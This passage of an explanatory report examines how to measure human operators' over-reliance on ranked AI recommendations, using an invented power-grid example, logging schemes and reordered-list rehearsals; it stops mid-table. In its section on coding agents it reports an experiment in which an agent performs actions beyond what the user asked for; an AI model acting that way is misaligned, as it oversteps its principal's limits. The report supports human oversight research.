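# Testing operator over-reliance on AI with reordered recommendations and logged choices

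## What counts as over-reliance on a ranked list of recommendations?

Over-reliance on AI means following an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong or worse than another available option. It matters most where an organisation keeps a person in charge of a decision to guard against the system's errors, since this works only if that person can spot a bad recommendation and reject it. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem for decades in other kinds of automation, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

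Many AI systems present their advice as a ranked list. A doctor may see five possible diagnoses with the most likely first, and a pilot may see a list of airports to divert to. The operator is the person who reads the list and makes the decision. Over-reliance is hard to measure mostly because an operator who compares all the options can look exactly like one who just takes the first.

### A grid controller and five remedial actions

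A high-voltage power line overheats if it carries too much current, so a grid controller has to relieve any line that is about to pass its limit. One remedy is switching, which means changing how lines connect inside a substation so that power takes another route. Another is redispatch, which means paying some power plants to produce less and others to produce more. Switching costs little, but a large grid has too many possible configurations for anyone to try them all by hand.

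*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype assistant for this job, which was run on a simulated grid. When a monitoring program detects a coming overload, a search program looks for actions that would relieve the line and shows the controller a ranked list of the best ones. The controller can test any of them in a power-flow simulation, and none takes effect on the grid until the controller confirms it. The list appears in under three seconds. The controller has between a few minutes and several hours to act, with the least time after equipment failures and unexpected swings in supply or demand.

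Suppose such an assistant forecasts that one line will carry 107% of its limit and offers the controller these five actions. The figures are invented.

| Rank | Remedial action | Load on the line afterwards | Redispatch needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the connections at substation A into two groups | 86% | none |
| 2 | Reroute one line at substation B | 90% | none |
| 3 | Split the connections at substation C into two groups | 95% | none |
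| 4 | Reroute the line at B and redispatch as well | 85% | 30 MW |
| 5 | Redispatch only | 93% | 80 MW |

The ranking score rewards relief of the line and penalises redispatch. Suppose a technician reported a sticking circuit breaker at substation A this morning, but nobody has entered the report in the system. The action at B relieves the line almost as well and does not need that breaker. An operator who knows of the report and reads as far as the second row has good reason to choose the action at B.

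The top-ranked option is the one the system scores highest, wherever it appears on the screen. The first-displayed option is the one at the top of the screen, whatever its score. In everyday use these are the same option, so it is hard to tell what the operator is responding to. An override is a choice of any option other than the top-ranked one, and the acceptance rate is the share of decisions in which the operator chooses the top-ranked option.

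The top recommendation can be wrong because of a bad forecast as well as a missing report. Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested their program's switching plans against errors in the wind forecast. They raised and lowered all wind output by 10%, and in two further runs moved it by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west of the grid. Compared with doing nothing, more than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share left lines far more overloaded.

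### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as a behaviour, namely adhering to AI recommendations or overriding them. Over-reliance is harder to define, and the published definitions differ enough that some cases count as over-reliance under one definition but not under another.

Schoeffer and colleagues describe over-reliance as overriding too few recommendations. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, instead measure the share of individual cases in which people follow an incorrect recommendation. If the system makes three errors in ten decisions and the operator overrides three recommendations, the operator has not overridden too few. But if all three overridden recommendations were correct, the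 operator has rejected three correct recommendations and followed all three incorrect ones. Schoeffer and colleagues account for this by counting correct and wrong overrides separately.

Under a rival definition in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), people over-rely if they trust AI advice when they would make a better decision on their own. A trainee who follows a poor recommendation but would have chosen something worse alone is therefore not over-relying. This definition suits an organisation that is deciding whether to use an assistant at all. However, applying it requires knowing what the operator would have done without the list, and there is no record of that if the operator has the list from the start. The other options on the screen are easier to compare against, so this report defines over-reliance as following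 a recommendation that was wrong or worse than another available option.

The words "or worse" are there because few ranked lists contain one right answer and four wrong ones. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied a tool that recommends actions to protect a grid against equipment failures. They found the correct answer hard to establish because operators can prevent the same violation in several ways, so they scored choices by the time taken, the amount of change made to the grid and the size of any remaining violations. Someone still has to decide how large a difference on these measures counts, since leaving a line at 90% of its limit when 86% was possible is hardly an error.

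Under-reliance is the opposite failure, where an operator overrides a recommendation that was right, or better than what they chose instead. Older writing on automation calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". According to research reviewed in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), people may under-rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Any test of over-reliance has to account for under-reliance too, because a test that only penalised acceptance would reward operators who override for show.

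Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence. It is a disposition, whereas over-reliance is something a person does on a particular occasion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list it among the mental mechanisms that researchers have proposed to explain over-reliance, along with complacency and cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to a tool). A strong automation bias does no harm when the machine happens to be right. Over-reliance can also arise without automation bias. Some people favour the first item in any list, whoever made it, and this produces a position effect, in which an option's place in the list alone changes how often operators choose it.

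### Trust is an attitude

Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is a subjective attitude towards the system as a whole, which develops over time, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Asking operators how far they trust the system therefore doesn't establish whether they over-rely on it. A controller who distrusts the assistant may still confirm its first suggestion because a line will disconnect in four minutes, and one who thinks highly of it may still check every row. Ibrahim and colleagues add other reasons people rely on a system, such as to save time, lighten their workload, avoid risk or explore what it can do.

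Operators' reported trust in a tool does not establish whether they over-rely on it. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. The tool, GridOptions, proposes remedial actions for congestion expected within the next 24 hours, and all eight senior operators who use it took part. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 69.2 out of 100, which the paper describes as moderate, and none of them failed any of the set tasks. But Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never offered a less than ideal solution during the test, so the results could not show whether any operator would have rejected one.

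The designers of GridOptions did have over-reliance in mind. The tool presents evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional tool would offer a single recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) credits this design with reducing both over- and under-reliance. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a study of what operators choose when the tool is wrong, not just a questionnaire about their attitudes.

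### Why agreement proves little

Suppose an operator takes the top-ranked option in 95 of 100 logged decisions. If the system was right in those 95, a perfectly careful operator would have produced the same log. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measuring reliance as acceptance of advice does not separate people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgement agreed with it. The acceptance rate also does not determine the quality of the decisions. If a system is right 70% of the time and an operator accepts 70% of its recommendations, together they can be right in anything from 40% to 100% of cases.

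Over-reliance is harder to detect from logs when the system is better. Careful and careless operators choose differently only when the top-ranked option is not the best, and a good system produces few such cases. A year of logs from an excellent assistant might contain only a handful of decisions that help distinguish the two kinds of operator.

In the laboratory, researchers' standard way around this is to ask people for an answer first, then show them the AI's advice and see who switches. Schoeffer and colleagues note two drawbacks: many real decisions include no independent first answer, and people may stick to the one they gave. For a controller with minutes to act, working out a plan before seeing the list would also use up the time the assistant is meant to save.

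An operator who confirms the first row without reading the others has not over-relied in the strict sense if that row is right. This habit still worries organisations, because it will lead to over-reliance when the first row is wrong. Tests therefore have to detect the habit as well as the mistakes it has already caused.

### Reasons for taking the first option

The same click can have at least four explanations.

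1. The option looks best on inspection. The operator has compared the rows and agrees with the system, which is what the organisation wants. One reservation is that the comparison often rests on figures from the system itself. In the pilot experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people without required lending expertise judged 12 loan applications with the help of AI advice that was wrong in four of them. Participants who also saw a predicted financial outcome for each option tended to follow the advice more often, especially when it was wrong.

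2. The operator trusts the ranking. It has been right before, and checking it again seems a waste of effort. With a very reliable system this can be a sensible use of limited time, as long as the operator knows the conditions in which the system does badly.

3. The operator has not read the other options. Time has a lot to do with this. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, had TenneT operators think aloud in two sessions and found that their decision-making depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain but there is little hurry; close to real time it is the other way round. The same controller might well read five rows in the evening and one row the next afternoon.

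4. Deviating is costly. An override may call for a written justification or a call to a supervisor, and if it turns out badly there may be an inquiry, while an operator who followed the system can point to the system. Such an operator may have read everything, preferred the action at substation B and confirmed the action at A all the same. Training in how to read the list would do nothing for this person.

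Several of these may influence a single decision, and a record of the final choice is not enough to distinguish inattention from trust.

### Logged choices and reordered lists

A posteriori validation means judging logged choices afterwards, against outcomes, simulations or expert review. Some of the necessary records already exist in safety-critical work. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, air-traffic control systems log every action controllers take, including voice communications. The framework lists accepting the AI recommendation unchanged among the controller's possible decisions. For the overloaded line, a useful log would hold the five options, their order and the operator's choice. Reviewers could then simulate the four actions the operator passed over, since, as Jakubik and colleagues point out, only the chosen option has an outcome that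 can be observed in the real world. The great strength of this method is that it uses real decisions made under real pressure, but when the operator and the system agree, reviewers cannot tell from the log why they agree.

A dry run is a rehearsal on simulated or past cases, in which choices have no real effect. It is therefore safe to show the options in a permuted ordering, one other than the system's own, without telling the operator. The action at substation A might now be fourth and the 80 MW redispatch first. An operator who weighs the options should choose much the same action wherever it appears, while one who takes whatever comes first will order an expensive redispatch that the system ranked last. This test can be run even when all the recommendations are sound, whereas the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated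 advice. Its weakness is that operators may read a list more carefully in a rehearsal than they do on shift, which is a good reason to keep the log as well.

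## What can a record of operators' choices show afterwards?

Validation after the fact depends on what the log records. If a control-room system stores only the action that took effect, its entry for the overloaded line might read "reroute at substation B, 14:32". That entry would not show whether the operator overrode the assistant, or whether any list of recommendations was on the screen.

### What to log

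This table continues the invented grid example. The operator knows about the sticking circuit breaker at substation A and chooses the action at B.

| Item | Example entry | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Every option, as displayed | Five actions with their loads and redispatch | To judge the options the operator passed over |
| Score of each option | A 0.91, B 0.88, C 0.79 and so on | To tell a near-tie from a clear lead |
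| Displayed position of each option | A first, B second and so on | To distinguish the first-displayed option from the top-ranked one |
| Choice | Reroute one line at B | To identify acceptances and overrides |
| Time taken | 48 seconds | To find choices too quick for anyone to have read the list |
| Details opened | Power-flow simulations for A and B | To see which options the operator examined |
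| Reason given | "Breaker at A sticking" | To learn what the operator knew and the system did not |
| Software version | 3.2 | To avoid mixing decisions from before and after an update |
| Outcome | Line peaked at 91% | To compare the forecast with what happened |

The log should store the options exactly as the operator saw them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. In 31 of the reports, the problem was partly that an approval request gave the user too little information. These requests showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and a command that runs a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A reviewer who later reads a full description of the effects, which the user never saw, may wonder how anyone could have approved them.

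Operators may choose an action that isn't on the recommended list. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting grid operators enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the recommended ones, so the log should record these too. Overrides also take several forms. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and AI coding agents, sorts users' pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. A grid controller might similarly add 10 MW of redispatch to the recommended action, refuse it, or confirm it and reverse it ten minutes later. A log that records only whether the operator pressed "confirm" would count the late reversal as an acceptance.

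The time an operator takes and the details they open are the closest a log comes to recording attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. But *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) reports that some grid operators run many simulations to assess a situation while others rely on their expertise. An experienced operator may compare all five rows without opening any details, so it makes more sense to compare operators with their own usual habits than with each other. If an operator who normally runs three simulations runs none during a serious overload, that deserves a closer look.

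Organisations can ask operators for a one-line reason after a random selection of all decisions. Asking only after overrides makes overriding more work than accepting, which encourages the over-reliance being tested.

Few people keep records like these, at least in software development. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and only 41 reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Records can lack outcomes even in control rooms. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* mentions a common complaint that the consequences of grid operations are poorly monitored, which leaves operators without feedback on their own decisions. Legal logging duties and staff reactions to being monitored also affect what an organisation can keep.

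### How a posteriori validation works

With the log in place, the review itself has six steps.

1. Decide what counts as a wrong recommendation before looking at anyone's choices. For the grid, the rule might be that the top-ranked action is wrong if another action would have left the line at least five percentage points cooler for no more redispatch. Reviewers who set this margin later can make the same operator look careful or careless.

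2. Select the decisions to review. It is tempting to look only at overrides, since they are few and stand out. But every case of over-reliance is among the acceptances. The usual compromise is to review all the overrides and a random sample of the acceptances.

3. Reconstruct the situation as it was when the operator decided, including the forecast and any reports available at the time.

4. Judge every option on the list, before finding out which one the operator took.

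5. Add the operator's choice, and sort the decisions into four groups: right recommendations taken, right recommendations overridden, wrong recommendations taken and wrong recommendations overridden.

6. Calculate what share of the wrong recommendations the operator took, then look at the time and the details opened in those cases for signs of why.

Someone other than the operator should judge the recorded choices. In the radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, software records diagnoses for audits and a senior radiologist reviews the decisions. The framework also describes looking for patterns in data from days or weeks of decisions. This suits over-reliance, because any operator could accept a single wrong recommendation.

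### Outcomes, simulations and experts

The fourth step needs a yardstick for judging the options, and there are three to choose from.

Real outcomes are the obvious standard for judging choices and aren't artificial, but as Jakubik and colleagues point out, they exist only for the chosen option. If the line peaks at 91% after the reroute at B, nobody learns what splitting the connections at A would have done. Outcomes also depend on luck, since a poor choice looks fine if the wind drops an hour later. Diagnoses are easier to judge because the patient has the same disease whatever the doctor decides, so a later test can settle which of the five suggestions was right. But a doctor who dismisses a disease may never order the test for it.

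An ordinary employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by collecting the outcomes first. They had 528 people act as applicants, who did timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals then chose between pairs of these applicants, with or without advice from an AI system, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done. Because the researchers also had results for the rejected applicants, they could calculate that most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI.

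Simulation replay can judge all the options in a real log. Reviewers load the state of the grid from that afternoon and run each of the five actions. It is worth running each action twice, once with the forecast the operator had at the time, to test the decision, and once with the wind and demand that followed, to test the result. However, a replay usually relies on the same model of the world as the assistant, and so repeats its mistakes. If no one enters the sticking breaker at A in the system, the replay will put the line at 86% after the action at A and 90% after the action at B, and it will score a sensible override as slightly worse than the recommendation. Only the operator's note about the breaker would alert the reviewers. Many fields also have no simulator good enough for this.

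In blind expert review, experienced colleagues judge the options without knowing how the system ranked them, which one the operator chose or how things turned out. The options should appear in a shuffled order, because an expert who sees the AI's favourite at the top may be swayed as easily as the operator was. Experts can consider things that no simulation includes, such as a breaker with a reputation for failing, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. At least two should judge each case separately. If they cannot agree on the best option, which will happen fairly often in grid control, the case should not count against the operator.

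A grid operator could reasonably combine the two methods by replaying every decision in the sample and sending the experts all the cases where the replay's result differs from the operator's choice, plus some where they match. Without the matching cases, the experts would never see an error that the operator missed and the simulation did not reveal.

### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

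Suppose two operators, Ines and Tomas, each make 1,000 decisions with the same assistant. For each operator, its top-ranked option is right in 900 decisions and wrong in 100. A review of every decision gives these invented figures.

| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations taken | 850 | 900 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations taken | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 80 |
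| Acceptance rate | 92% | 92% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong recommendations taken) | 70% | 20% |

Ines and Tomas both took the top-ranked option 920 times, so a manager who saw only the acceptance rate would think they worked the same way. But Ines followed 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations, while Tomas followed only 20. Ines also rejected 50 correct recommendations, so even if all 30 of her justified overrides led to a good choice, she would have made 880 good decisions, fewer than the 900 she would have made by accepting everything. Tomas could have made as many as 980.

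The acceptance rate cannot distinguish them because it adds together two different things:

acceptance rate = (share of recommendations that are right × how often the operator takes right ones) + (share that are wrong × how often the operator takes wrong ones)

The acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.92 for Ines and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 for Tomas. Even when the system's accuracy is known, the acceptance rate gives only one equation with two unknowns, the share of right recommendations the operator accepts and the share of wrong ones. With this system, a 92% acceptance rate is compatible with any level of over-reliance from 20% to 100%. At 100%, an operator accepts all 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 80 of the 900 right ones.

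Few organisations can review all 1,000 decisions. Suppose reviewers check all 80 of Ines's overrides and one in ten of her 920 acceptances. If they find seven wrong recommendations among the 92 sampled acceptances, they estimate that she accepted 70 in total. She also overrode 30 wrong recommendations, so they estimate that she accepted 70 out of 100, or 70%, which is the true figure. But the sample could easily have contained four wrong recommendations by chance, and the estimate would then be 40 out of 70, or 57%. With eleven, it would be 79%. A better system makes fewer errors, so reviewers have to sample more acceptances to find enough of them. The same four counts, of right and wrong recommendations accepted and overridden, are the starting point for the formal measures of reliance.

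### Approval rates for AI coding agents

Some of the largest records of people accepting or rejecting AI suggestions come from coding agents, which ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. The user approves or refuses one proposed action instead of choosing from a ranked list, but an approval rate has the same weakness as an acceptance rate.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, quotes an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. These rates don't show whether refusals fell from 7% to 3% because users became less careful, because the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or because it asked about different things.

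Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve requests without reviewing them, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point weakens the first. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would mean 300 refusals, which could include all the dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Users therefore do not approve everything, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does. The company's test with 1,053 paid testers provides much stronger evidence than either this figure or the 97%, because the right answer was known. One request per session displayed an obviously dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. However, the testers had less to lose in this practice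 environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic published the test to explain why an automatic check would replace manual approval for many users.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually let through 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%). If they approved all the other actions, their overall approval rate would have been about 77%. This does not show that they were more careful than Claude Code's users, who approved 97%, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment deserved a refusal and nobody knows the equivalent share for Claude Code.

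In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved something without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. An organisation therefore can't assume that people who are careful with one kind of decision are careful with another, so it has to log each kind separately. Knowing about the dangers didn't guarantee care either, since 70% of developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

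These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and they do not show whether the approved actions did any harm. Approving an action without close review can also be reasonable. Some of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* rely on a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that limits the damage an agent can do, and require approval only for actions that go beyond it. Another clicks through repeated requests without looking closely. Both habits would raise the approval rate, and a log of clicks would not distinguish them unless it also recorded whether the agent was in a sandbox.

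### Overrides can be mistakes too

Acceptance proves little, and the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university is good evidence that overrides do not prove independent thought.

The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. One group decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants what their system did, and told those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

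Participants followed the two systems equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their frequent overrides did not remove the generic system's bias. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and the generic system led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

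The researchers had asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so having an AI adviser did not change their effect. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair system partly to favour the applicants they liked. To improve oversight, they suggest reviewing overrides, among other measures. A log is well suited to this because it would show if one person had overridden the system a hundred times in favour of German applicants, which would be hard to justify even if each override looked reasonable on its own.

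In the experiment, whether an override counted as an error also depended on the measure used. Overriding the generic system usually reduced earnings, but some of the same overrides were right on grounds of fairness. Before counting operators' errors, an organisation has to decide which of the two it wants from them.

An operator can be right to reject a recommendation and still make a bad decision. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to difficult questions. When the model was wrong, 61% of responses adopted its suggestion, and only 28.9% of those that rejected it were correct. At that rate, Ines's 30 justified overrides would have produced about nine good decisions. A trained controller should do better, because the participants were members of the public answering questions on which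 the model had low confidence. Reviewers still need to check both what the operator rejected and what the operator chose instead.

### What a fixed order hides

With a good standard for judging recommendations, a record of choices can show that an operator took a wrong one. But as long as the system's ranking matches the order on the screen, even another year of decisions can't show whether the operator was responding to the ranking or to the position.

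Xu and colleagues had a version of this problem with GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The source file always stores the correct answer first, and the researchers' interface kept that order. People chose Option 1 in 38.2% of 513 GPQA answers, compared with 20.9% of 1,618 answers to other multiple-choice questions, where the order was random. Xu and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that people favoured the first position.

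But on GPQA, Option 1 is always the correct answer. There are four options, so people who guess at random will choose Option 1 a quarter of the time. People who know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest at random will choose it in *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 of cases, which comes to 38.2% if *k* is about 18%. People who knew none of the answers but were drawn to the top of the list could have produced the same figure, as could a mix of knowledge and position preference.

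The 20.9% figure does not establish whether people tended to favor the first option. In the other question sets, the correct answer was usually somewhere else, so people who knew it would usually have avoided Option 1. Those sets could also have anywhere from two to eleven options, so the rate expected from guessing is unclear. If anything, the low figure gives little reason to think that these people favored the first option in general. The case illustrates a flaw in reasoning from a fixed order, but it is not evidence about how people treat AI advice, because it involved exam questions rather than AI rankings.

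When Xu and colleagues read through the questions on which people had AI help, they noticed that in two of the question sets, the correct suggestion people missed was often the second of the two. They suspect that people fix on the first suggestion and discount the other. This may be right, but the first suggestion has two advantages. People read it first, and they may also assume the model rated it higher.

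An existing log that includes the scores can help a little in explaining why operators choose the top-ranked action. When two actions score 0.90 and 0.89, they are almost equally good, and operators who weigh the options should choose each about half the time. If they choose the higher-scoring one in 85 of 100 such near-ties, the small difference in quality can hardly be the reason. The remaining explanations are the action's position on the screen and the operators' trust in the ranking, and telling them apart requires showing the top-ranked option in a different position.

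## How is a dry run with reordered recommendations set up?

In a dry run, the organisers move the top-ranked option by showing the same list to different operators in different orders.

### Choosing the cases

Each case needs a known best option. Without one, the organisers can tell that the order changed people's choices, but not whether those choices were worse. Past decisions that reviewers have judged are a good source of cases, because they are realistic and include an assessment of every option.

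Which option is best depends on what the organisation wants. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) evaluates switching plans on four objectives, including the worst-case load on the lines and the number of switching actions. In the invented example, the 80 MW redispatch leaves the line at 93% of its limit, a higher load than after the actions at substations A and B, but it is better than both on the number of switching actions because it needs none. Before the rehearsal, the organisers have to decide how much each objective counts, or else use only cases in which one option is best on every objective.

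Calculations can also produce recommendations that no operator would carry out. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators possible grid layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for optimisation software. The same question can help screen recommendations for a dry run, as long as the people who answer it don't take the test. If a local rule forbids the action in the fourth row, operators will ignore it wherever it appears, so moving it won't show whether they rely on the order.

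The top-ranked option should be right in most cases, as it is in live work, or operators will soon learn to distrust the list. The test should include a few past cases in which the system was wrong. Near-ties are also worth including, though neither choice counts as an error.

### Fixing the options

Every operator must see the same options with the same figures. If the assistant recalculates during a session, one operator may be offered a better action than another, and a difference in their choices may have nothing to do with the order. The organisers therefore save each list and replay it.

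This kind of dry run would be harder with the interfaces that Koster and colleagues propose for future control rooms. Operators would add constraints and ask the AI for new plans, so each operator would soon have a different list. A dry run could still reorder the initial list and record a provisional choice before allowing any changes.

Operators also need a way to reject the whole list and enter their own action. Otherwise, someone who dislikes all five options has to pick one, and picking the option displayed first will look like over-reliance.

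### Four ways to change the order

The table shows four manipulations applied to the overloaded line example. A, B and C are the switching actions at those substations, B+ is B with 30 MW of redispatch, and R is the 80 MW redispatch alone. The system's own order is A, B, C, B+, R.

| Manipulation | Order on the screen | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | Random, such as C, R, A, B+, B | Effects of every row, including neglect of the lower ones | Small effects, unless there are many decisions |
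| Swap of the first two | B, A, C, B+, R | A pull towards the first row when two options are close | Operators who read two rows and stop |
| Full reversal | R, B+, C, B, A | Operators who take the first row even when it holds the lowest-ranked option | Operators who notice and read from the bottom |
| Clearly inferior option first | C, A, B, B+, R | Operators who confirm the first row without checking it | Over-reliance when the first row is only slightly worse |

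A full shuffle of five options puts the top-ranked one first only one time in five. It is the only one of the four methods that moves every option through every row. With it, a tester could find that operators often choose the action at B from the second row but seldom from the fourth, which would suggest that they stop reading partway down. The drawback is that there are 120 possible orders, so each one appears rarely.

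A swap is hard to notice because either option could plausibly be listed first. Operators who know about the sticking breaker should prefer B in either order. Suppose that 80% of the operators who don't know about it choose A when it is listed first, and 45% choose A when it is listed second. The options are identical in both versions, so the merits of A cannot explain the drop.

Reversing the list gives the sharpest contrast, but it leaves C in the third row and so provides no information about C. Frequent reversals are also easy to spot, and an operator who notices them can find the system's highest-ranked option at the bottom and keep choosing it.

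C is a safer choice than R for the inferior option because it leaves the line hotter than A or B with no saving in redispatch, whereas someone might choose R to avoid switching. An operator who confirms C has probably not compared the rows. Rejecting C is much weaker evidence that the operator did compare them, since one glance at the 95% is enough to reject it. Putting C first does not plant an error, as long as nothing on the screen presents C as the system's recommendation.

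### Scores, colours and labels

On a real screen, the top-ranked option usually stands out in other ways too. It may have the highest score, a green background, a "recommended" label or a preselected button. The organisers have to decide whether each of these moves with the option, stays in the first row or disappears.

Suppose cues such as the label and score all move with the option. Everything on the screen is still true, but A now sits in the third row with a green label and a score of 0.91. An operator can choose the green label without comparing the options, and the results will show no position effect. The organisers might then wrongly conclude that operators compare the options. The scores are also visibly out of order, which reveals the test to operators.

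If the label and the green background stay in the first row, the screen wrongly presents C as the system's recommendation, which is a planted error. Operators who choose C may be responding to the label, the colour or the position, and the test cannot separate these effects.

Removing the scores, colours and labels gives the clearest test of the effect of order, but the screen then no longer matches the one operators use on shift. The organisers should remove them from every list, including those in the system's own order. Otherwise, their absence from some lists could explain any difference in operators' choices.

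The predicted load and the redispatch must always move with their action, since they are the evidence an operator is supposed to weigh. Less obvious features are also worth checking. If the software preselects whichever action is in the first row, an operator who just presses Enter will choose it, and the result will partly measure the preselection.

### What to compare the permuted lists with

The basic comparison is between choices made with the reordered recommendations and choices made with the system's own order, on the same cases and the same screen. Live logs are a poor substitute for rehearsing with the original order because people may behave differently in a rehearsal than in live work.

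Even with the labels gone, operators who are used to seeing the best option first will probably assume that the system ranked the first row highest. The organisers can prevent this by using an openly unranked list, where they tell operators that the order is random. Any advantage the first row keeps is then a position effect. If the first row has a much larger advantage when the organisers shuffle the list secretly, operators were also following what they took to be the ranking.

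Another group can work without the AI. Wenskovitch and colleagues made this comparison at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, by having their participant alternate between cases with the tool's recommendation and cases with only the usual simulator and operating procedures. The comparison shows how hard the cases are and whether the tool helps. But an operator without the tool has to think of the action at B before choosing it, so a difference could come from having the list as much as from its ranking.

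A further group can follow the usual laboratory method and commit to a choice before seeing the list.

### When operators see the context first

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. In each of two phases, 90 online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. One group first viewed information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. Another viewed it and answered questions about it, and a third never saw it. Everyone then studied charts of the planned landing, decided whether to go ahead, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The study didn't use a ranked list or a time limit.

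In the first phase the AI was always right, and final decisions agreed with it about 90% of the time whether or not people had seen the background information. But first decisions agreed with the AI in roughly 60–85% of cases among people without the information, and 80–95% among people with it. A log of only the final decisions would not have shown how much more the people without the information depended on the AI to reach the right answer.

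In the second phase, the AI was right in only 60% of cases. When it was wrong, participants with more background information were less likely to end up agreeing with it. Their agreement fell only towards 40%, though ideally it would have been zero. They also reported more effort.

The experiment by Srivastava and colleagues is good evidence that relevant information helps people catch errors, but it doesn't show that the same information helps more if it comes earlier. They present their technique as giving context before the recommendation, but the comparison group never got the context, and the AI failed in particular weather conditions that the other two groups could see. In a dry run, everyone should therefore get the same information at the same point. If some operators hear about the sticking breaker before they see the list and others hear afterwards, the organisers could mistake an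 effect of timing for an effect of the order of the options.

### Assigning the orders

People remember cases they have already solved, which is a problem for the simplest design, showing each operator the same case twice in different orders. In the study by Wenskovitch and colleagues, the participant met one scenario three times, never twice on the same day. He took 591 seconds on the first attempt and 194 on the second. On the third, with the tool available, he reused his second solution from memory and the recorded time was zero, so that result can't be used to evaluate the tool.

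Counterbalancing avoids the problem by showing each case's recommendations in different orders to different operators. Suppose eight operators each work through 20 cases. The organisers divide the operators at random into four pairs and the cases into four sets of five.

| Operators | Cases 1–5 | Cases 6–10 | Cases 11–15 | Cases 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | System's order | Swap | Reversal | Shuffle |
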